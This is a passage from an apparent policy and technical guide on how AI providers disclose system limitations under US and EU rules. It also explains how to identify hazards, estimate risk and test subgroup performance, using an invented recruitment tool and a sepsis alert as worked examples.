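Many tools that advise doctors are outside device law. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software for health professionals, on several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will now also refrain from enforcing device rules against tools that give a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Tools covered by the exclusion or this policy also escape the labelling rules, so nobody has to give doctors a list of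 contraindications, even though the exclusion is based on the assumption that doctors can judge the recommendations for themselves.

### Source attributes in health record software

Another US rule briefly covered part of this gap. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to health department figures in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, certified software reaches more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

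ONC's 2024 rule, known as HTI-1, required certified software to make 31 "source attributes" available for any predictive tool it came with. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* notes that simpler tools based on clinical evidence needed only 13. The 31 covered the tool's developer and funding, intended use and patients, training data, fairness, validation, performance and maintenance. Under the heading "cautioned out-of-scope use", developers had to describe the tasks, situations or populations for which they cautioned against using the tool. The full list, reproduced in *Source attributes* by the software company Health Samurai, also required "known risks, inappropriate settings, inappropriate uses, or known limitations".

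This wording was more direct than Article 13's risk clause because it called for the caution itself. But HTI-1 covered only known risks and limitations, not foreseeable ones.

According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a developer that supplied a predictive tool as part of a certified product had to include the attributes, even if another company had made the tool. This requirement did not apply to a model that a hospital built for itself.

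Developers had to write the attributes in plain language and make them available to users by the end of 2024 (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). In its explanation of the software's required functions, ONC (2024) allowed hospitals and clinics, but not developers, to limit access to a select group of users. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

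For example, EHRYourWay, which sells health record software, publishes attributes for an AI tool that suggests diagnoses. Under limitations, it gives the general disclaimer that suggestions "may be inaccurate, incomplete, or inappropriate". But it also discloses that the tool does not use the patient's full history unless that history is in the notes of the current visit. So if an important earlier illness is missing from today's notes, a doctor knows that the tool has not considered it. Under cautioned uses, the company states that it has not validated the tool for children, rare diseases or complex conditions affecting several organ systems. The caution about children is easy to apply, but the one about rare diseases may come too late, because doctors often learn that a disease is rare only after diagnosing it. The company gave useful information under the heading HTI-1 prescribed, along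 with a good deal of padding.

### The repeal of the source attributes

ONC has withdrawn the requirement. Its HTI-5 rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that start on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule removes the requirements to display source attributes for predictive tools, for developers to apply risk management to those tools, and to keep both up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The source attributes therefore remain a legal requirement for about three more weeks.

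ONC's proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes only 14. It still removes what ONC calls the AI "model card", although a large majority of the public comments opposed this, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the whole rule and does not show what the model cards cost.

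Clinicians rarely opened the cards, which is a good reason not to rely on the cards at the bedside. It is a weaker reason to abolish them because, as some commenters pointed out, the main readers were the hospital staff who choose software, approve it and monitor its safety. One of these staff might prevent a bad purchase by opening a card once before the hospital buys the tool, and a count of how often clinicians opened the cards would not include that use.

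Relying on the other two regimes for safety does not replace the lost information either. Many decision-support tools fall outside FDA review. The anti-discrimination rule applies to hospitals and other health care bodies that use the tools, and ONC had promoted the source attributes as a way to help them comply. A hospital must still make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses characteristics such as race or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it will have no right under the certification rules to learn from the developer what the tool uses.

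Hospitals can still demand the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again whenever the model changes. A large hospital group could probably insist on this. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people who know what to ask for, and it depends most on the developer's knowledge because it is least able to run its own tests.

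### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, was the American law that most resembled the AI Act. It covered high-risk AI systems used in decisions about, for example, jobs, housing, loans and health care. A developer would have had to give deployers a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses, and documentation of its "known or reasonably foreseeable limitations". The documentation also had to explain how the system should be used, how a person should monitor it and how it should not be used. Article 13 only implies this last requirement.

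No developer ever had to comply with Colorado's 2024 AI law. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026, as Government Technology reported. Then, on 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the 2024 law will not take effect.

The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, for example by ranking job applicants. It drops the annual impact assessments and the developer's general duty to take reasonable care but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce the replacement, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

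Developers must still tell deployers about limitations. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, they must disclose intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and instructions for appropriate use. The list does not include foreseeable limitations or harmful uses, though a news summary may omit details of the statute. If the new duty covers only known limitations, developers can reduce what they have to disclose by testing less, which the 2024 wording would have made harder.

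The new law also gives developers a reason to describe the intended use carefully, because, as 葉 explains, a developer is liable in a discrimination case only if the deployer used the technology as intended. A precise statement of intended use protects the developer and informs the employer, but an unrealistically narrow one would protect only the developer.

Companies do not yet know exactly what they must do. The attorney general's department issued an interim draft of the implementing rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that final rules would arrive only shortly before the law applies and asked for at least twelve months after publication. The department has offered only to concentrate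 enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Until 2030, companies also have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

A lawsuit could still delay the law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the act's disclosure duties were compelled speech, which means unconstitutionally forcing companies to express a message. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes a court order of 27 April under which xAI will wait to ask for an injunction until Colorado has adopted final rules for the old law or its replacement. The order did not decide the constitutional question. American courts have generally been more willing to uphold duties to disclose plain facts about a product than duties to express contested opinions. A duty to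 disclose that "the tool ranked people with career gaps lower than expert recruiters did" should therefore be easier to defend than a duty to say that the tool may discriminate.

### California's rules

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, must publish a report on its website. Among other things, the report must state the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use. The law appears to still be in force, since 葉 cited it in September 2026 as an example of state regulation aimed at general-purpose models.

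Restrictions on how a model may be used do not necessarily show its limitations. A developer may forbid using a model for fraud because the model would be good at it, and permit legal research although the model sometimes invents court cases. Only the ban on fraud has to appear under "restrictions". Larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, but those summaries would not cover invented cases either. A company that builds a legal assistant on such a model can therefore learn from the report what its contract forbids, but not necessarily where the model fails.

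California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They mainly cover what a business must tell the people it makes decisions about, so they do little to help a business learn about its supplier's product.

### The rules compared

The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | What triggers the duty | In force? |
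|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Users and, where relevant, patients | Supplying a medical device | Yes, since May 2021 |
| US device labelling law | Manufacturer | Users, chiefly clinicians for prescription devices | Marketing a medical device | Yes, but the FDA's AI guidance is a non-binding draft |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Developer of certified health software | Users, subject to the hospital's access settings | Supplying a predictive tool as part of a certified product | Yes, until 28 December 2026 |
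| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developer | Deployers | Supplying a high-risk AI system | No, repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer | Deployers | Supplying technology that materially influences consequential decisions | From 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | The public | Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, since January 2026 |
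| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployers | Supplying a high-risk AI system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

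## How to find the circumstances that create risk

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but it doesn't prescribe a method. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, sets out a procedure, though the draft may still change. Anyone can read its contents list and many of its definitions for free, but the German edition of the full draft costs at least €173.40.

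According to the headings of clause 6, the provider first describes the intended purpose, the reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the characteristics of the system that affect risk. It then identifies hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations, and estimates each risk. Annex A gives examples, Annex B explains how the concepts relate, and Annex C covers fundamental rights.

A company that starts from its existing risk register will miss some harms to people. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out that the general ISO vocabulary of risk is about an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to people. A corporate register lists lawsuits and lost customers. It will omit an applicant who never learns why an employer rejected her, because she causes neither.

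### The chain from hazard to harm

CEN-CENELEC defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. A *risk scenario* is the course of events that leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation.

For the sepsis alert, the hazard is a score that varies widely without a blood count. In the risk scenario, a patient arrives already septic, the laboratory is slow, and the score happens to be low. The situation becomes hazardous when a nurse relies on that score, and the harm is late treatment. The instructions should warn about a missing blood count in the first hour, a condition the provider finds by working through the steps between the hazard and the harm. Writing down only "unreliable score"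 and "untreated sepsis" would be accurate but would not tell the nurse when to avoid relying on the score.

The chain also helps in estimating the probability of harm, which under the draft includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Makers of medical devices often multiply the probability that the hazardous situation occurs by the probability that it then leads to harm. If one patient in 50 gets a misleadingly low score, and one in ten of those patients comes to harm because nobody notices in time, the probability of harm is one in 500. The provider can estimate how often scores are misleadingly low, but it needs the hospital's help to estimate how often nurses notice in time.

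### A purpose that a test could contradict

For the invented recruitment tool, "Helps employers find the best talent" is no use as a statement of purpose, because no test could show it to be false. A usable version might read:

> The tool ranks applications for warehouse jobs in Germany. It compares each CV, a German-language text file, with the employer's job description and scores how well the applicant's experience matches. The recruiter uses the ranking to decide which applications to read first, and decides herself whom to invite.

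A tester could check nearly every phrase of this paragraph, and it also reveals a problem before any testing. If the recruiter gets 250 applications and has time to read 40, choosing "which to read first" decides which get read at all, and the tool in effect rejects 210 people. The provider should either say so in the purpose statement or find out whether its customers read to the end of the list.

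### People, inputs and settings

Next, the provider lists who uses the system and whom it affects. The users here include the recruiter, the warehouse manager who sees only the shortlist, and the administrator who sets up the software. The system mainly affects the applicants.

Dividing applicants only by the characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as sex, age and ethnicity, would leave out some vulnerable groups. CEN-CENELEC's definition of a vulnerable group also covers people whose socio-economic circumstances expose them to more risk, including those whose livelihood depends on the system's decisions. The circumstances can be temporary, such as a change in health, migration or the loss of a job. The provider of a recruitment tool should therefore also list people returning from illness, people who have recently moved to Germany, and people who have been out of work.

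To find the inputs that create risk, the provider can follow one application through the software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides such tools into five stages. The software extracts facts from the CV, turns them into lists of numbers that it can compare, scores the applicant against the job, and produces a shortlist, and then a person decides. At each stage, the provider can ask what comes in, in what form, and what happens if it looks different. For example, the extraction stage may misread a two-column CV and record ten years in one job as two.

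The settings include the number of applications, the time available, and the other software that handles the ranking. An employer's applicant database might display only the top 50 names, and the provider of the ranking tool might never have seen that screen.

### Listing safe conditions or unsafe ones

Engineers of automated vehicles formalise this kind of list as an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions they have designed a driving system for. A system's domain might be motorways with clear lane markings, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 60 km/h. The vehicle must hand over to the driver or stop safely when it is outside those conditions.

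The domain lists safe conditions, so it excludes anything the engineers did not think of. A list of unsafe conditions that mentions only snow and fog would permit driving through smoke from a field fire. Forgetting a condition may therefore get someone hurt if the provider lists unsafe conditions, but it only makes the product less useful if the provider lists safe ones. This is a strong reason to prefer listing safe conditions where errors are serious and the deployer can check the conditions beforehand.

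A list of safe conditions can include combinations that no one has tested. Six conditions with four possible values each make 4,096 combinations, and few companies will test them all. The provider may know that the system works in rain and that it works at night, and assume that it works on a rainy night.

The recruitment tool's domain could be CVs in German, supplied as text files, for warehouse jobs in Germany. An employer can check all of these conditions, and they rule out French CVs and scanned ones without the provider having to study either. They do not protect an applicant whose CV meets them but describes an unusual life. The provider could restrict the domain to "applicants with continuous employment", but the employer would need another way to assess everybody else, and might not create one. For a tool that judges people, it is better to list safe conditions for files and jobs,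 and to add the specific dangers that remain within those conditions.

### What makes a misuse reasonably foreseeable

Under *Recital 65* of the EU AI Act, foreseeable misuse covers uses that may reasonably be expected from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the particular system's characteristics and use. According to CEN-CENELEC's notes, this includes the behaviour of all relevant types of user.

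The definition does not specify who must be able to foresee the misuse. The British standards body BSI is more explicit in its safety standard for scrapers (large earth-moving machines), which covers misuse "reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer". The word "reasonably" suggests that the test is what a competent provider of such a product would expect. If the test were what each manufacturer happened to foresee, a careless company would have fewer duties than a careful one.

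Machinery designers have long expected operators to take the easiest way through a task, lose concentration, and keep a machine running under pressure when they ought to stop it. Recruiters behave in much the same way. A recruiter with 250 applications and one free afternoon will stop reading before the end, and the tool's ranking gives her a convenient place to do so. An employer that has paid for the tool will also try it on office jobs. A manager may use it to score current employees when deciding whom to make redundant, since he already has their CVs.

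The provider often already has evidence for such predictions. If the product has a button that hides everyone below a chosen score, automatic rejection is foreseeable. Customers' questions to the support team and sales demonstrations are just as informative. Misuse can also come from interaction with other systems, for example when applicants use a chatbot to rewrite their CVs to match the job description. The provider need not plan for far-fetched uses, such as an employer allocating parking spaces by score, unless someone has asked for this.

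Punzi and colleagues have turned the Act's requirements into 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools. To answer one of them, a provider lists the foreseeable misuse scenarios and states how likely each is, what harm it could do, and how and where in the software the provider has dealt with it. The researchers developed the questions with staff of an Italian bank but have not yet measured whether using them uncovers more problems.

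The provider is the first to decide doubtful cases, though an authority can later ask it to demonstrate that its system complies. Until then, if the provider wrongly dismisses a misuse, nobody guards against it, and the affected people bear the risk. Providers should therefore put doubtful cases on their internal list. Adding a line there takes almost no effort, whereas an extra warning in the manual takes up every reader's time. The provider can decide later whether to include the warning.

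The list will be evidence that the company knew of the danger, and lawyers may object to it for that reason. But leaving out a foreseeable misuse gives little protection, because the duty to disclose covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones.

### Methods for finding hazards

A group of engineers brainstorming hazards will think of some, mostly ones that resemble faults they have fixed before. More systematic methods differ from each other mainly in where they start.

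| Method | Starting point | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode analysis | A component that fails | Misread files, missing data, outages | Harm from components that work as designed |
| System-theoretic process analysis | An unsafe action or interaction | Over-reliance, missing feedback, wrong use of an accurate output | Detailed technical faults |
| Interviews with deployers and affected people | Their experience | Workarounds, time pressure, harms the designers never considered | Errors that nobody can see |
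| Incident databases | Events that someone reported | Proof that a kind of harm can happen | Harm that nobody noticed |
| Records of similar products | Complaints, faults and corrections | Recurring weaknesses | Dangers of new functions |

In failure mode analysis, engineers go through the components one by one and ask how each could fail, why, and with what effect. For the recruitment tool, they would soon find the problem with two-column CVs. The method suits engineers because they can work from the design and know they have finished when they reach the end of the component list. But because the analysis starts from failures, it may miss problems in a component that does what its designers asked, such as a scoring component that faithfully reproduces past recruiters' choices, including the prejudiced ones.

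In system-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts start from the losses they want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. For each action, they ask whether it could be unsafe to take it, not to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late.

In the recruitment example, one action is inviting an applicant to an interview. Failing to invite a suitable applicant is unsafe, and this can happen even when every component works, if the recruiter never reaches that application. The diagram also shows that the recruiter gets no feedback from rejected applicants. Asking the same questions about the pneumonia model would have revealed the danger of sending home the patients with asthma whom it rated as low risk. However, the analysis takes practice,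 can produce more scenarios than a small company can investigate, and doesn't show how likely they are.

Interviews show how people work in practice. A recruiter might mention that when she sees an unexplained gap in a CV, she phones the applicant, which the tool cannot do. Applicants can describe harms an engineer would not think of, but they cannot report errors they cannot see. A dozen interviews can also show what can happen, but not how often.

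An annex to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft of the standard that became EN 18286, recommends consulting potentially affected people directly, or independent experts such as human rights organisations where that is impossible. It also recommends starting before design work begins, since the answers may lead the provider to change the system's intended purpose. After release, a provider is more likely to add a paragraph to the manual than to change the purpose.

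Incident databases are easy to search and can show that a danger is realistic. For example, Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". After that, no provider of a recruitment tool could reasonably claim that learning from past hiring posed no foreseeable risk to women. But public databases rely heavily on press reports, and the press seldom covers unfair rejections. Finding no incidents is weak evidence of safety in a field where people do not know they have been harmed. Complaints about similar products, including the provider's own earlier versions, are more detailed, though competitors rarely share theirs.

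For most systems, a provider should search incidents and similar products first, because this takes only a day or two. It should then apply failure mode analysis to the software and system-theoretic analysis to the way people use it. A small company that can run only one workshop should probably use it for system-theoretic analysis and include a few recruiters. Its engineers are likely to find broken components during ordinary testing, but that testing will not show what happens to applications that nobody reads.

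### From a right to a way of infringing it

These methods come from industries that try to prevent injuries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes hazards in safety engineering as things that could do physical, environmental or, increasingly, some psychological harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), citing the Commission's research centre, notes that the EU's AI standards are its only product standards of this type to cover fundamental rights. Few safety engineers have experience with fundamental rights.

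A provider can start with a right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and ask whom it protects and from what. The provider then identifies the decision the system contributes to and asks how an output could weaken that protection. For example, the right to non-discrimination protects job applicants from worse treatment because of characteristics such as sex, age or disability. If a system helps an employer decide whom to interview, an output could weaken this protection directly, by marking down women, or indirectly, by marking down something more common among women. EU employment law covers both, although an employer can sometimes justify an indirect disadvantage.

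CEN-CENELEC's definitions distinguish absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with on certain conditions. Some rights bind only the state, while others, such as protection from discrimination, can also bind private employers. Under these definitions, interference does not require any loss, and the person need not be aware of it. If the tool lets a manager read applicants' health details without their consent, it interferes with their privacy even if he soon forgets the details.

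*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) recommends considering how vulnerable people are and what measures already counter the hazard. An applicant who can ask for a second review is better off than one who gets an automatic email, even if the tool treats both equally badly.

### Estimating probability and severity

To estimate a probability, the provider has to decide what it is the probability of. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on this choice. Suppose the recruitment tool has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an unfair rejection each time it handles an application. If it handles 40,000 applications a year, the provider should expect about four unfair rejections a year, and the chance of at least one is about 98%, assuming the cases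 are independent.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn against treating unobserved harm as impossible. If a provider reviews 300 applications and finds no unfair rejection, a simple count gives a probability of zero. But a true rate of 1% would still produce that result about one time in 20, and would mean 400 unfair rejections among 40,000 applications. A provider that relies on the simple count can lower its estimated risk by looking at fewer cases. Gasiola and colleagues call such practices "risk hacking". They advise regulators and companies to estimate probability under several interpretations, so a cautious provider in this example would record both zero and 1%.

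Severity is harder to estimate, especially when the harm is to someone's rights. Doctors broadly agree how bad a broken arm is, but losing a fair chance at a job leaves no visible injury, and it matters more to someone with no savings than to someone with another offer. The total harm also depends on how far the effects spread. If 30 employers use the same tool, all 30 may unfairly reject the same applicant, and each will think it made only a minor mistake.

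Interference with rights has no natural unit of measurement. Courts sometimes award money for it, and Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. But it would be odd to conclude that 100 such transfers are as bad as one injury valued at €40,000. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy.

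Assessors can instead rank harms as, say, minor, moderate, serious or very serious, without claiming to know the distance between them. CEN-CENELEC's definition of severity allows this because it does not require a number. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* goes further and gives each Charter right a score based on severity and probability. Such scores make it easier to compare two versions of a product, but they can look more exact than the judgements behind them.

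Multiplying the scores is particularly risky because a rare catastrophe can rank the same as a regular nuisance. A harm with severity 10 and frequency 1 gets the same product as one with severity 2 and frequency 5. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor considers how bad the harm would be and then how probable it is. This suits providers at this stage, because they can often judge how bad a harm would be before they have any data on how often it happens.

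### One suspected problem

For the recruitment tool, several of these steps lead to the same feature of a CV, a period without paid work. Such gaps are common among people returning from illness, recent migrants, the unemployed and parents who have cared for children. Punzi and colleagues ask providers what they assume about features such as work history, because these can indirectly disadvantage certain groups. The developers trained this tool on past applications and recruiters' verdicts on them. If those recruiters distrusted gaps, the tool probably marks applicants down for them too, and it cannot ask applicants to explain them. The provider might record the following.

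| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool may give lower scores to applicants with career breaks, whatever their experience |
| Risk scenario | A woman with eight years of warehouse experience applies after three years caring for her father. The tool ranks her 130th of 250 |
| Hazardous situation | The recruiter reads 40 applications and rejects the rest unread |
| Harm | The applicant loses a fair chance of the job. Because women take more breaks to care for relatives, this may be indirect sex discrimination |
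| Relevant misuse | An employer hides all applicants below a chosen score |
| Severity | Serious: it affects her livelihood, may recur with every employer that uses the tool, and she cannot detect it |
| Probability | Unknown. Career breaks are common, but nobody has measured their effect on the score |
| Basis | Training data, recruiter interviews, Amazon's experience |
| Status | Suspected. Test before release |

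The record should also include the date, the version of the tool and the names of those who took part, so that someone can reopen the question when the software changes. An entry that describes an irreversible harm also affects the system's design, because under CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. An applicant may not get a second chance at the same job, so the provider would have to consider how long a rejected applicant might take to discover what happened.

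"Unknown" is the right entry for probability at this point. If the provider wrote "low" because no customer had complained, a colleague reading the file a year later might mistake it for a finding and cancel the test.

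## How to test where performance fails

A provider that suspects its system performs worse for certain people or inputs can check by counting errors separately for each group. This requires test cases with reliable correct answers, and enough of them in each group. A provider that can calculate overall accuracy already has such cases, so it often only has to sort them into groups.

### What the recruitment tool's average hides

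Suppose the provider of the recruitment tool collects 2,000 applications from people qualified for the job. The tool wrongly rejects 160 of them, or 8%, by ranking them too low for a recruiter to read. Because the provider suspects that career breaks matter, it separately counts applicants with a break of more than 12 months.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected | Rate | 95% interval |
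|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career break over 12 months | 120 | 30 | 25% | 18% to 33% |
| Everyone else | 1,880 | 130 | 6.9% | 5.9% to 8.2% |
| All | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | 6.9% to 9.3% |

The intervals reflect the uncertainty from testing only a sample of applicants. If the provider repeated the test many times with new applicants, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in far fewer than one in a million tests.

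People with a long break make up 6% of the sample but 19% of the wrongful rejections. At everyone else's rate, the tool would have wrongly rejected about 8 of these 120 people, about 22 fewer than it did. The group is so small that the overall rate barely reflects this gap, and an engineer who monitors only that rate might overlook even a large change. If the provider closed the gap completely, the overall rate would fall only from 8% to 6.9%. If the tool wrongly rejected half the group, the overall rate would rise only to 9.5%.

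### Why the gap may be sex discrimination

The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) defines indirect discrimination as occurring when an apparently neutral criterion or practice would put people of one sex at a particular disadvantage. A criterion or practice is exempt if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. The directive's ban on indirect discrimination covers job selection criteria in both private companies and public bodies.

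Marking down career breaks may disadvantage women, even though the rule applies equally to men, because women change their work more often to care for others. Eurostat's *Reconciliation of work and family life* reports that 82% of the people in the EU who had cut their hours for childcare in 2018 were women, and that 5.9% of women, compared with 2.5% of men, had cut their hours or interrupted work to care for an ill, elderly or disabled relative. Neither figure counts breaks of more than a year, so the provider should record the sex of its own test applicants.

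Suppose the sample contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 96 of the 120 people with long breaks are women. If the tool treats men and women with the same history alike, it wrongly rejects about 87 women and 73 men. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four, so a provider that tested only by sex would probably report no problem. Yet women receive about 17 of the 22 extra rejections among people with long breaks. The test by sex misses this because more than 900 of the 1,000 women have no long break.

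An employer might argue that employment gaps predict poor work. *BiasLab*, which studied language models' views on workplace questions, found no published research that settles whether people with gaps perform as well as others once hired. The argument is also harder to make here because all 2,000 applicants were qualified. *PopResume* (2026) gives auditors a way to separate differences explained by job-relevant qualifications from those that arise through stand-ins for a protected characteristic, which is close to the question a court would ask.

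If a rejected applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The provider's test results could be such facts. A court would still have to decide whether the disadvantage is large enough and whether the employer can justify it.

*BiasLab* (2026) also asked ten models whether candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, and all ten leaned towards saying they do. These answers can't replace a test of how the models score CVs, because a model can agree with the general statement and still mark down an individual CV for a gap.

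### Who counts as qualified

The 25% figure is reliable only if the applicants were correctly judged to be qualified. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that outside testers rarely have a large set of CVs whose correct ranking is known. If a provider used the verdicts of past recruiters who distrusted career gaps, the test would understate the problem, because those recruiters would have classed many good applicants with gaps as unqualified and the 120 would not include them. It would be better to have several recruiters judge the applications afresh, some of them with the dates hidden.

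Matched pairs avoid much of this difficulty. The tester copies a CV, inserts a two-year break, leaves the skills and total experience unchanged, and compares the two scores. The tester doesn't need to know whether the applicant is qualified, only that the break should make no difference. The comparison also helps show whether the score drops because of the break itself or because of something that often accompanies one, such as an older qualification.

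Researchers have mostly used paired CVs to test the effect of names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on CVs with names that suggest a Black or a white applicant. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favored the Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. A provider can't learn from such a test how its tool handles career breaks.

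Testing in pairs can also show a gap that isn't there. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined 41,717 comparisons in which a model had to choose one of two CVs. The answer format and the order of the CVs made one group appear to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of the other. A tester should therefore show each pair in both orders and allow a tie, or have the tool score each CV on its own.

### Combinations of characteristics

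British police search the Police National Database with face recognition software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how often the software returned a match for somebody who was not in the database. Such a false match can make the person in the returned picture a suspect. At one threshold, the rate was 2.7% overall, 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Testing only by sex and by ethnicity separately would have hidden how high the rate was for Black women and how low it was for Black men.

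At a stricter threshold, the software made no false matches, but it found only 86.9% of the Black people in the database, compared with 91.3% of white people and 97.9% of Asian people. A provider therefore has to test at the thresholds its customers will use.

The laboratory's evaluation also shows that a large test may include few people. Its 3,914 searches for people not in the database used photographs of only 401 volunteers, 60 of them Black women. Searches using photographs of the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less information than searches using photographs of new people would. The laboratory put the standard error of the overall rate, a measure of its uncertainty, at 0.5 percentage points, about twice what it would have been if every search had been treated as independent.

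Test results also apply only to the version tested. The laboratory tested version 5.5, which the police were using, but the current one was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. That may well be true, but someone has to repeat the test on the new version to confirm it.

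Subgroup tests are easy to leave out. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), AI agents that built and tested models for medical tasks checked performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid experiments. Even a diligent tester can only check performance for groups that the data identify.

### Stress tests with degraded inputs

In a stress test, the provider deliberately damages the inputs and measures how fast performance falls. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for models that read industrial sensors, and most of it would suit other systems. The provider describes the operational design domain, then lists scenarios that might cause trouble, using real cases where it has them and simulated faults otherwise. It makes each simulated fault worse in steps and plots performance against severity. Ideally, it has already decided what level of performance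 is acceptable. The scenarios in which the model performs worst help fill in a limitations field, which the paper links to Article 13.

For the recruitment tool, the provider could print 500 CVs and scan them at lower and lower resolution. Suppose wrongful rejections are 8% at 300 dots per inch, 9% at 200, 13% at 150 and 41% at 100. Testing only at 200 would have made scanning look harmless. Testing at all four resolutions shows that wrongful rejections rise sharply somewhere below 150, so the provider can give employers a minimum resolution to check on their own scanners.

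Artificial damage may not resemble real damage, though, and the tester will find only the weaknesses she thought to simulate. Applicants also photograph creased pages on kitchen tables, and the tool might handle low resolution and shadows separately but fail when a photo has both.

A tester may also overlook the hardware and software that run the model. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) ran the same medical models on the same inputs with different graphics processors and software frameworks, and some predictions changed. A provider should repeat part of its test on the hardware and software its customers use, or at least record what it used for the test.

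### Tests at a new site

A model that works where its developers built it may fail elsewhere, because people, equipment and working habits differ. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models. For the first sepsis model, the combined area under the curve was 0.65, well below the range Epic had reported, and results at individual sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. But Epic's model for predicting deterioration scored 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic had reported.

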